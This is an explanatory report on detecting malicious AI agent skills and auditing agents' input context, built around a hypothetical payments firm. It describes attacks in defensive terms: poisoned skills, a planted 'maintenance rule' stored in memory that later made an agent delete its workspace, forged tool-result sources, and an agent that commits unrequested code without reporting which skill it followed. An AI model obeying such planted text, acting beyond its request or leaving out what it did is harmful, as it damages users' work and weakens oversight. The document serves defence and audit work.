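Running a skill in a test helps more than scanning it without running it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports on SkillDetonate, a sandbox scanner from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. On a synthetic benchmark, it caught 97% of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 2%. It also caught 87% of real malicious skills, which is the better guide for a company because it comes from real cases. Most of the real skills it missed contained a harmful step that the agent did not carry out during the test.

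Truong-Le and colleagues also found that sandbox evidence improved detection the most. Their sandbox runs a skill, blocks harmful actions and records the attempts. They measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. A model that read only the skill's contents scored 0.70. Adding the sandbox record raised the score to 0.85, and adding pattern rules as well raised it to 0.89. The complete system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones.

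Developers ran most of these tests on their own scanners, which usually outperformed the others. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.925 for its own detector on a reviewed sample, far above Cisco's and NVIDIA's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's detectors for critical issues caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills. But they found those malicious skills by checking what their scanner had flagged, so the set excluded any it had missed entirely. Independent testers have got malicious skills past the scanners they tried.

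### How often scanners agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but only 0.69% were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

The scanners' results differ partly because the scanners examine different things. Of the skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of those labelled suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. Antivirus engines recognise malware in bundled files, whereas SkillSpector mainly assesses instructions and permissions. These comparisons do not show which scanner was right, because the labels came from a language model that was given the scanners' results.

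Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people examined 180 skills without access to the scan results and decided which had a concern that called for human review. Of the skills with such a concern, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged an estimated 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern rules 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

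The reviewers behind that last figure flagged any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so it does not mean that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malicious. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover. The figure still suggests that a lack of alarms is a poor reason to skip reviewing a skill that handles customer data.

On skills.sh, too, scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33.

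If the payments firm's 24 outside skills resembled those on ClawHub, at least one of the registry's three scanners would flag about 13 of them, but probably none would be flagged by all three. Reviewing every alarm would mean reading about half the skills, while acting only when all three scanners agree would make them almost useless. The firm would do better to judge each alarm by what it reports. Known malware in a bundled file is a reason to reject a skill immediately, while a warning about broad permissions should be discussed with whoever wants to use the skill.

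The rest of a skill's repository can help to judge whether a flagged skill is suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues had a model compare skills with the projects around them in 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 judge had flagged. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Each check cost about one cent.

Most of the other 99.48% were probably false alarms, since two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. Some may still have been malicious. The model read only short extracts from each project, and a case remained suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill inside a respectable-looking project could pass.

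### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. For example, if 20 of 10,000 skills are malicious, which is close to the lowest published rate, a scanner that detects 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag about 19 malicious skills and 200 harmless ones.

- It flags 97% of the 20 malicious skills, or about 19.
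- It flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless skills, or about 200.
- It therefore raises about 219 alarms, of which 19 are real, or about one in eleven.

The next table repeats the calculation with other measured rates.

| Scanner and test | Malicious skills found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate, synthetic attacks | 19 | 200 | 1 in 11 |
| SkillDetonate, real malicious skills | 17 | 200 | 1 in 12 |
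| Truong-Le and colleagues' complete system | 17 | 832 | 1 in 50 |
| Cisco with a language model, as tested by Ou and colleagues | 16 | 2,635 | 1 in 163 |

The false alarm rate affects the workload far more than the detection rate does. Lowering detection from 97% to 87% hardly changes the number of alarms, but raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 26% adds more than 2,400 reviews.

These estimates may be too pessimistic for ordinary skills. Zhao and colleagues ran SCS on 66,157 skills from ClawHub. It flagged 2,473, and after running and reviewing these, they confirmed 627, about a quarter, as malicious. Malicious skills were more common on ClawHub than in the example, at nearly 1%. SCS also flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless skills there, compared with about 24% in the researchers' test set, perhaps because that set contained harder cases.

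Reviewing 219 alarms at half an hour each would take a small security team about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Ten out of eleven reviews would find nothing, so the reviewers might well start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

The payments firm can avoid most of this work by scanning only the skills that somebody wants to install. With 24 skills and a false alarm rate of 2%, it should expect one false alarm at most. At Cisco's rate of 26%, it should expect about six, which is still manageable. A false alarm does little harm if the skill is optional, because the firm can leave it out.

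### What a clean result leaves open

A clean result from a good scanner is useful evidence that a skill is safe. In the example, one skill in 500 is malicious before scanning. Among the skills that SkillDetonate passes, at its 87% detection rate, the figure falls to about one in 3,800. Among those that pass Cisco's rules alone, at the rates Ou and colleagues measured, it falls only to about one in 515.

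These figures describe the files as they were when scanned, not instructions that a skill fetches later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that has the agent download the skill's files again whenever the site announces a new version. A scanner can flag the download command, but it cannot examine future versions of the files.

A scan result applies only to the version scanned. An organisation should store the result with a checksum of the scanned files and scan again before accepting an update. Most scanners examine one skill at a time, so they would pass a skill that reads customer records and another that publishes reports, even though an agent with both could publish those records.

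Whether a skill is acceptable can also depend on the task and the company. ClawHub gave a clean verdict to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes into local files through the user's existing login, while SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill is open about what it does and the score describes the access the user is accepting. An individual may be comfortable with that access, but a firm that discusses customers' disputes in its meetings may not be.

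A verdict of "malicious" should be interpreted with the same care. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser skill that promotes ways to get around websites' bot detection, although the skill may not harm the person who installs it. The firm might still reject such a skill, but it would have no reason to replace its passwords.

A scan of the files does not show how a particular agent will behave. *AgentTrap* (2026) calls such scans "useful but incomplete" because they cannot establish that a given model and harness will handle a malicious skill safely.

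### Scanning as a cheap first filter

Scanning is still worthwhile, mainly because it takes so little time. In tests by Ou and colleagues, scanners that used only rules took less than a second per skill, and those with a language model took between 7 and 97 seconds. Help Net Security reports that SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, so the firm could run all 24 outside skills through a sandbox in about an hour.

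Attackers who publish in bulk also make scanning easier. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Once an analyst recognises one such skill, a pattern rule can find close copies in seconds. A careful attacker who targets one company is harder to catch, but a company is more likely to come across bulk-published malicious skills by accident.

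Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until somebody has reviewed it. After deleting the 17 copied skills it never wanted, the payments firm could scan the remaining seven outside skills and set aside any with a critical finding until someone can explain it.

Seven skills are few enough for a person to read in full, including the ones that passed the scan. Scanning first saves that person from reading skills that the firm already has good reason to reject. The firm should also scan its own 12 skills, since a colleague may have left a password in one. Those files may describe internal systems, so a scanner with a compact local model would be better than one that sends them to an outside service.

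## Auditing the full input context

The payments firm has scanned and read its skills, but the model does not receive those files exactly as written, because the harness drops, adds and summarises text.

An audit of the input context therefore examines the exact text that the model received at a given step, with the provenance of each part. It has seven steps:

1. List every input, with its scope and owner.
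2. Capture the input that the harness assembled in real sessions.
3. Record the source, version, reviewer and standing of each part.
4. Check for duplicate skills, contradictions, dead references and rules that no control enforces.
5. Run the same tasks with and without each input.
6. Record every later change.
7. When something goes wrong, trace it to the text that caused it.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and few have studied audits. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers relevant to the security of agents that third parties can extend. Of these, 33 presented attacks, defences or benchmarks, three were audits and two dealt with operations.

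### Capturing what the model received

The inventory lists each input, the sessions that load it and a person who can change or delete it. The payments firm's project instruction file has many authors, so the firm has to appoint an owner. If nobody will take responsibility for an input, the firm should consider deleting it.

The next step is to capture real sessions. A coding agent that runs on a developer's machine sends its input to the vendor over the network, so the company can route that traffic through its own server and keep a copy. The copy would probably include the system prompt. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company has only the logs that the vendor provides.

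Yan and colleagues saved the skill listing that the model received in each run of their experiments. In all 243 runs where a developer's personal skill overrode the project's, the listing left out the project's skill. Someone who checked only the files on disk would have missed the omission.

The firm then matches each part of the captured text to an entry in its inventory. Some text may have no entry, such as a file that an instruction file imports or a new tool description from the ticketing supplier. The firm should read this text first, because probably nobody there has reviewed it.

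Developers have different personal files and memories, so one session is not enough. The firm could capture the context of several developers' sessions at the start, after the agent moves into a subdirectory with its own instructions, and after compaction.

### Recording where each part came from

The firm records a few facts about each part of the input, including its version. The version is a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. The entries below are invented.

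| Part of the input | Source | Version | Last reviewer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Security team | 7c1e… | Compliance officer, September 2026 | Binding |
| Project instruction file | Payments team | b04a… | Nobody for the whole file | Binding on code style only |
| `session-handoff` skill | Public collection | 9f2c… | Nobody | Optional procedure |
| Ticket 4812 | A customer | e815… | Nobody | Information only |
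| Memory about refund approvals | The model, from ticket 4812 | 33d7… | Nobody | Information only |

A text's standing is what the firm allows it to do. The memory in the last row came from a ticket and has the same standing as that ticket, so it cannot authorise a refund.

The harness should write these records, because a model can misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness must also record the source of each tool result when the tool returns it, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it stopped this attack.

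The firm can detect changes by checking its inputs against these hashes at the start of each session. If a hash is new, somebody reviews what changed and reruns the tests that involve that input. This works even for inputs the firm cannot freeze, such as the ticketing supplier's tool descriptions.

### Checking the text

The firm can do four checks before it runs the agent.

An organisation with 40 skills can look for duplicates by having a model check each of the 780 pairs. In Yan and colleagues' study, a model judged whether a request meant for the first skill could go to the second, based only on their names and descriptions, and whether the two skills did the same job, based on their full text. Comparing the wording of descriptions is an unreliable way to find duplicates. Among pairs from different projects with similarity scores below 0.9 (1 is identical), the model confirmed only 10–37%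 in each similarity band as doing the same job, while some pairs with quite different wording did the same job. A person should confirm the model's findings.

A model can list contradictions between skills, instruction files and policy, and a script can find dead references. The owners still have to decide which of the contradictory texts is right and check for outdated policies.

Finally, the firm notes beside each important rule which built-in control or hook enforces it. Many entries will probably be "none", because few security rules in public instruction files have a matching built-in control. The firm can then decide which unenforced rules are worth writing a hook for.

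### Testing what each input does

Reading a skill does not show whether it changes the agent's behaviour. For that, the firm has to run the same tasks with and without the skill and check its core functions, the requirements that a competent model would not meet unprompted. Much of Yan and colleagues' method would work in a company:

- Extract the core functions before any run, and quote the skill's own words for each.
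- Write the request as a developer would, without naming the skill or its conventions.
- Run each automatic check on the untouched project first, because a check that already passes there is not measuring the agent's work.
- Start every run in a fresh container with no real credentials.
- Do not let whoever judges the output know which skills were installed.

The researchers found an average of 8.4 core functions per skill, and at most ten. At that rate, the firm's 40 skills would have about 336 core functions. Scripts could check 327 of the 921 core functions that mattered most in the experiments (36%), and a model judged the rest. Writing the checks would therefore be a large part of the work.

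If the firm writes 20 tasks and repeats each five times, each set of skills takes 100 runs. Testing all 40 skills together, and then again with each skill removed in turn, requires 41 sets, or 4,100 runs. Testing every pair of skills requires 780 sets, or 78,000 runs.

Yan and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of the cost. Its 6,368 Claude Code runs cost about $5,550 and took 542 hours of agent time, including the guard experiment and repeated runs. That is about $0.87 and five minutes per run.

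| Test | Runs | Approximate cost | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, then remove each of 40 skills | 4,100 | $3,600 | 350 hours |
| Every pair of 40 skills | 78,000 | $68,000 | 6,600 hours |
| Full set, then remove each of 23 skills | 2,400 | $2,100 | 200 hours |
| Every pair of 23 skills | 25,300 | $22,000 | 2,200 hours |
| Each of 40 skills on three tasks of its own, with and without it | 1,200 | $1,000 | 100 hours |

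Deleting the 17 unwanted copied skills first would leave 23 and cut the cost of the pair test by two thirds.

The firm's actual costs could be much higher. The study used projects of at most 15 starting files and divided its runs among three models, including the small Haiku 4.5. Its cost figure also excludes the separate model that drafted the tasks and judged most of the results. Costs also depend on the choice of agent. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in tokens used per solved task.

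Twenty tasks are too few to test 40 skills by removing one skill at a time. If each task calls for one skill, at least 20 skills have no task, and removing them will appear to make no difference. The test in the last row of the table is therefore the best one to start with, because it uses fewer resources than the others and gives every skill a chance to affect the results.

Five repeats are also too few to reliably find a rare failure. If the agent breaks a rule in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will show no breach (0.9⁵). The firm would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It should do that many only for rules whose breach would do serious harm, such as the ban on logging card numbers.

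For most other questions, running new tasks is more useful than repeating old ones. When Yan and colleagues repeated runs, the agent made the same choice about whether to use the installed skill in 88.9% of comparisons, so a second run usually added little.

With 40 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about two skills will seem to matter by chance. Removing a skill also shortens the list the model chooses from, which can affect how often it uses the others. The firm can control for this by replacing the removed skill with an unrelated one of similar length.

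### What the harness should record while it runs

A test can show what an input usually does, but the firm also needs to know what happened in a particular session. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at every state transfer, meaning whenever it moves information between the model's context, the session history, the agent's memory and the outside world. They define eight transfers, and the table covers the four that matter most to the payments firm.

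| Transfer | What the harness records | Checks that need no model | Checks that need a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories; which rules have a control | Compare the hashes; apply a fixed policy to stored labels | None |
| Compaction | File names, other identifiers and user constraints that the summary kept or dropped; a link to the full transcript | Search the summary for each identifier | Decide whether the summary still contains each constraint |
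| Memory write | The source of the memory, who wrote it and what it may authorise | Reject a memory without an acceptable source | Decide what the memory may authorise |
| Action | The tool and its arguments; where the input came from; the approval, how often the agent has used it, and the time | Compare the action with permissions and data policies | Predict the action's effects, if the firm wants this |

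The other four transfers are reading a tool's output, merging memories, undoing work and handing a task to a subagent.

The harness counts how many times the agent uses each approval because one approval could otherwise cover several actions. Without this count, an agent that crashes and resumes after a developer approves a refund might issue the refund twice.

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so editing or deleting a record breaks the chain. The harness keeps the records in a store that the agent cannot change. The harness can put short codes in the record and keep the full text elsewhere.

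Shah and Kathrotia built this system in Python and tested it on 240 runs. Half were normal and half contained a deliberate fault. There were six types of fault, with 20 runs each:

- an injected instruction with a false source
- a constraint that disappeared during compaction
- a memory that had lost the limits on its use
- an old approval that the agent reused after the harness had undone some work
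- an incomplete undo
- a subagent that exceeded its permissions

The researchers compared their records with two simpler kinds of log. One follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and the other lists only tool calls.

| What the harness records | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged by mistake | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
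| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, with only the checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The model-based checks added little here because they were needed for only one kind of fault, in which a summary kept every identifier but lost a constraint through rewording. The source links were the most important part of the records. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

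These scores are probably much higher than a company would get. The researchers chose the faults themselves, their records have a field for each type of fault, and they did not test the system on live company work. The system raised no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The low scores for ordinary logs are easier to trust, because a log that leaves out memories and summaries cannot show that one of them caused the problem.

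The checks that need no model each took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond, and a thousand records without the full text take up about half a megabyte. Most of the effort is in changing the harness. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding source labels, then compaction and merged memories, and finally the records needed to undo work. The payments firm could follow the same order, though it would need its vendor's help with any transfer that the harness does not expose.

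### Component lists and graphs

State-transfer records describe sessions, but a security team also needs to know which components are installed across the company so that it can, for example, find every copy of a skill that turns out to be malicious.

For ordinary software, companies use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the packages in a program with their versions and dependencies. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend SBOMs to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding the model, the system prompt, a hash of the agent's initial memory and the connected tool servers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes listing each skill's version, hash, permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. This list uses CycloneDX, a format that companies'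 existing vulnerability software can read, so it may be the easiest of these proposals to adopt.

A list of components does not show how much the agent can do with them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore records each tool's description and parameters, because these affect how the model uses it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) lists what the agent may do. An ordinary list may show that the agent has a browser library, but not whether it can send an external email without approval. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that the list should also show which agents can call which tools, how memory spreads information and which safeguards cover high-impact actions.

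These would all help the payments firm find an affected machine or decide whether to allow a new skill. But the firm couldn't use them to work out why the agent took a particular action, because they describe the installation, not what happened in the session.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph called Agent-BOM, which has two layers. One contains the agent's installed parts, such as models, prompts, skills, tools and long-term memory. The other contains what happened in a session, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which action used which skill. An auditor starts at a suspicious point, follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects, and then applies a rule to decide whether what happened was a violation.

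In one test on OpenClaw, an attacker sent the agent a command, disguised as a maintenance rule, to delete its workspace, and the agent stored it in memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted the workspace. The graph connected the deletion to the stored memory and the original message. A log of the later session alone could not have shown that connection.

Li and colleagues tested only four attack scenarios and report no error rates, so it is unclear how often the graph would miss a cause or identify the wrong one. The graph also includes the model's reasoning, which can suggest where to look but may not reflect why the model acted as it did. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the harness's records, such as which files the agent opened.

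A harness can also use a graph to stop an action before it happens. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces each proposed change back to the text that supports it, and blocks the change if trustworthy text does not justify it. In a test with 320 attacks, this lowered the attacks' success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. Without attacks, the agent still completed 87.5% of tasks and used about a quarter more tokens.

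ARGUS treats the system prompt and the user's prompt as trustworthy from the start. Claude Code sends instruction files in a user message, so a system like ARGUS might also trust a stale or malicious CLAUDE.md. To prevent this, an organisation would need to give each instruction file its own entry in the graph that records the file's source and how far to trust it.

### Tracing an unwanted commit

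Suppose a developer at the payments firm asks the agent to write a handoff note so a colleague can continue the work tomorrow. The agent writes the note and replies that it is ready, but it also commits half-finished changes to the settlement code. The colleague discovers these changes the next morning.

The firm has not yet deleted the copied skills, so the agent has two for this job. The payments team's `payments-handoff` forbids any change to git, but `session-handoff`, from the public collection, instructs the agent to commit all open work. The developer does not know that `session-handoff` exists, and the agent does not name either skill in its reply.

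The firm goes through the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Where to look | What the firm finds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asked for a commit | The request in the captured input | The request mentions only a note |
| An instruction file calls for commits | Context assembly record | The approved versions, with no such rule |
| A memory favours commits | Context assembly record | No such memory |
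| A summary dropped a ban on commits | Compaction record | The session was too short for compaction |
| A ticket or file contained an instruction to commit | Records of tool output | No such instruction |
| The agent followed a different skill | Record of tool calls | The agent opened `session-handoff` before the commit and never opened `payments-handoff` |

The last row shows the immediate cause. An ordinary log of tool calls would be enough to find it, as long as the log includes the skill files the agent opened. But if the cause had been a memory or a bad summary, that log would have shown only the commit.

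The captured input shows why the agent chose the wrong skill. The list of skills exceeded its size limit, so the harness had dropped the description of `payments-handoff` and kept the one for `session-handoff`. The model saw only a name for the first skill, but a description that matched the request for the second. Checking the firm's list of approved files would not have revealed this, because both skills were correctly installed.

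This is only a likely explanation, since the agent might have committed the work anyway. To test it, the firm can restore the project to its earlier state and repeat the request ten times with the setup unchanged, ten times without `session-handoff`, and ten times with the missing description restored. At the study's average price, the 30 runs would cost about $26. If the commits stop when the firm removes the copied skill, that is good evidence that the skill caused them, but if they continue, the firm has to look for another cause.

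The firm can then delete `session-handoff`. It should also add an ask rule for `git commit`, so the harness waits for approval before running it, whichever skill the agent has read.

### How well software finds the cause

A person can trace one commit by hand, but a long session may have hundreds of steps. Researchers are developing software that analyses the record of a failed task and identifies the step that caused the failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three early methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such records.

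Newer models and methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three early methods with recent models, and they found the right step in 15–38% of cases. Its own method, which traces how each step used the results of earlier ones, found the right step in 49–53%. In about 70% of cases, the method's answer was within three steps of the right one, so a person would often need to read only a small part of the record.

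Deng and colleagues give an example in which an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16 and gave the wrong total at step 19. Their method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

Many methods for finding the step that caused an agent to fail pick one that comes too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, explain that one wrong click can lead to error messages and failed retries that look more suspicious than the click. Their method assigns some of the blame to the earlier steps that later ones relied on. Without access to the correct answers, it found the right step in 47.6% of the automatically generated records in Who&When and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The second figure is rough because its test set had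 only about 29 records.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text records, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 76–80% of cases. But simply giving a model the whole record and asking for the faulty step worked in 68–72% of cases, compared with 15–18% on the original benchmark, so most of the improvement comes from easier cases. *ReCast* (2026) describes how each failed run in Who&When Pro was made by inserting a single error into a successful run. Company incidents can have several causes, and some have no obvious error.

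The unwanted commit would be difficult for these methods because the agent completed the task, so there is no failed result to start from. The methods also identify a step, but the firm already knew which step contained the commit. It needed to find the text that led the agent to make the commit, which requires a record of the model's input.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' security fixes that passed their tests but left the code vulnerable. The mistake rarely began at the step where the agent edited the code, and judges looking for its origin agreed least when they had only the final file. Companies should therefore keep a record of the agent's intermediate steps as well as the finished work.

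### What the records can miss or expose

Even an exact copy of the request may not contain everything that affected the model. To save time, the vendor's server can keep the results of earlier processing in a cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a harness cancelled part of a session but the server kept its cache. The cancelled text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although it no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time. The experiment used open models, and Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services that keep a session's state between turns. Customers of commercial models usually cannot see the cache, so starting a new session is the safest choice after undoing work.

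A model that checks whether a summary kept every constraint has to read the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest listing the user's constraints before any outside text enters the session, and having a fixed rule block or repair the summary if a constraint is missing. This protects the original list, but an attacker could still influence the comparison, so the harness should save the checker's input and answer for later review.

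Records of the agent's full input are sensitive because they include any passwords or customer bank details the agent reads. The firm can replace short identifiers with a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. An ordinary hash would protect a card number poorly, because an attacker could hash every possible number and look for a match. But investigators sometimes need the original text, so the firm has to keep some of it in an encrypted store that few people can open.

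Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the part of a session that produced a memory for as long as the memory exists, so that people can check where the memory came from. If the firm has to delete a customer's ticket, it should also find and delete any memories the agent drew from it.

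## Who is responsible, and how damage is limited

The payments firm's staff investigated and found which text had probably led the agent to commit half-finished code, but it is harder to say who should have prevented the commit. The vendor built a harness that drops descriptions when the list of skills is too long. A stranger wrote a skill that commits all open work, which may suit that person's own projects. An engineer who wanted one skill copied 18. The platform team had set no approval rule for commits, and the developer had asked only for a note.

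The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about this problem with an example in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment. Each agent makes a small part of the decision, and the logs are too fragmented to show which part was wrong. The payments firm has a similar problem with a single agent, because many people wrote the text that guided the agent's decision.

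### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What the firm can expect of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | The text that reaches its servers, but not which parts the firm regards as binding | The model, the system prompt and the harness | Fixes for faults in the product, and whatever the contract adds |
| A skill's author | The skill, but not the data or other skills it will meet | The skill, its later versions and the author's own web pages | Often nothing, because the author may be anonymous |
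| The registry | Every version that authors publish there | Listings and scans, but not installed copies | Enforcement of its own rules |
| The firm's platform team | Settings, credentials, installed components and any logs the firm collects | All of these | The duties that the firm assigns to it |
| The employee | The request, the agent's replies and any approval prompts | Personal files, skills and memories | Care with what appears on the screen |

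A skill's author knows what the skill does but not that it will run alongside customer records, and the platform team, which knows about the records, may never have read the skill. Someone at the firm has to assess what the skill could do with those records, because no outside party can.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published in July, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides duties among the companies that develop agents, the companies that deploy them and the cloud platforms that agents run on. Three of its ten principles are most relevant here.

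| Principle | Developer of the agent | Company that deploys it | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task and check access before each tool call | Decide which actions need fresh approval, and keep the agent from having broad access to the machine | Provide isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Issue credentials that show who authorised the agent and for what | Set identity policies, and renew or withdraw credentials | Tie credentials to one environment, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere |
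| Auditability | Build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning | Adapt the logs to the job, protect them and monitor them | No separate duty |

None of these three lists assigns any duty to skill authors or registries, although the report includes the open-source community among those who share responsibility. Under a later principle, deployers should test their own supply chain, so in practice the payments firm is responsible for the skills it installs. Model developers should also announce material changes to a model, such as further training, but the list omits system prompt changes, which can alter an agent's behaviour just as noticeably.

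Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the division is not law, but vendors often divide the work similarly in their documentation. According to the companion report, Anthropic's instructions for its computer-use tool advise customers to run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. Huawei Cloud gives similar advice for OpenClaw and warns customers not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

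Vendors' responses to security reports suggest what they accept responsibility for. Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the missing check behind Plugin4Shell, a fault in their products. But OpenAI planned no changes after NVIDIA's attack on Codex, which began with a malicious library. A customer should therefore expect a vendor to fix the harness, but not to take responsibility for every file it loads. The contract may promise more or less. Before signing, the customer should find out who pays if the agent leaks data and whether the vendor will give notice of changes to the system prompt.

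### Controlling what employees can install

Managed settings let the platform team apply the same restrictions on every machine, whatever a developer's personal settings permit. For example, a developer who is tired of approval prompts cannot turn off the one for `git commit`. These settings work only for actions the harness can recognise. By Ting Yan's strict count, they cover about 4% of the security rules in public instruction files.

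The firm can also restrict where skills and plugins come from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly checks. With an internal registry, a developer would install a reviewed copy from the firm's own server instead of searching a public site. This prevents two common accidents, installing a lookalike and receiving a new version that nobody has read. It does not help if an approved skill sends the agent to a web page that later changes, or if a developer pastes a skill into a personal folder. To block pasted skills, the harness would need a setting to ignore skills from outside the registry.

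Under the same guidance, organisations should include only components that the system's owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". By that standard, the payments firm should not have installed 23 of its 24 outside skills.

An internal registry is useful only if attackers cannot alter what is in it. In March 2026 Red Hat, which sells business software, recommended that companies restrict who can edit skill files, log every change and review each new version. It also suggested digital signatures, which would let an agent confirm who approved a file, but noted that no widely known scheme for signing skills existed. Until one does, a company can compare each file's hash with the hash recorded at review.

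Instruction files need a different arrangement because employees write them. The firm can name an owner for each file and have its code-hosting service require that person's approval before anyone changes the shared copy. The owner would then see a colleague's contradictory rule, or a line added by a malicious skill, before it reached everyone else. But the malicious library in NVIDIA's test wrote its AGENTS.md on the developer's machine during the task, so a review of the shared copy would have come too late to stop the agent from reading it. Personal instruction files and memories also bypass this review.

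The payments firm could assign its decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which actions the harness blocks or sends for approval | The platform team, after consulting the security team |
| Which outside skills and plugins enter the registry | The security team |
| What the project instruction file contains | The head of the payments team |
| Which customer data the agent may use, and where it may send it | The compliance officer |
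| Whether to withdraw a skill or credential in an emergency | The security engineer on duty, without waiting for the owner |

Withdrawing a skill from the registry leaves the installed copies in place, so the engineer also needs the authority to cut off the affected agents' access.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Some harmful text will get past any review, so the firm also has to limit what an agent can do after reading it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give another example, which is close to the payments firm's business. A company lets an agent sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. The company adds an outside scheduling component without checking what access it needs, and the agent checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who takes over the component can then use functions that should require a new check each time, and move on to the agents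 that handle billing and refunds.

Separate credentials would have limited the damage. The payments firm could give its coding agent an account that can read the test ledger but not the live one, and issue a short-lived credential when a job needs more access. A malicious skill that stole the agent's keys would then gain very little access. Red Hat says an agent should have no more permissions than the person running it, and fewer where possible.

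Giving the agent its own identity also lets people reading the logs tell its commits from the developer's, which they cannot do if it uses the developer's login. According to Bengio and colleagues, an extension to the Model Context Protocol lets a company use its existing login system to control which tools an agent may access on an employee's behalf. The security engineer could then withdraw access in one place.

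A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, even when the agent has valid credentials. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, because an agent with free access to one can use it to get around the limit on the other. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex turns network access off by default and lets the agent edit only the current workspace. Either network restriction would stop the "backup" skill from sending documents to an unknown server, but an agent could still apply an outdated refund limit, because that mistake happens inside the files it is supposed to edit.

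Companies should check what a restriction does in their own agent before relying on it. Red Hat recommends `allowed-tools`, an experimental field in a skill's header, to limit which tools the agent can use. In Claude Code, however, the header can list tools that the agent may use without asking. A reviewer who mistook that list for a limit would approve extra permissions.

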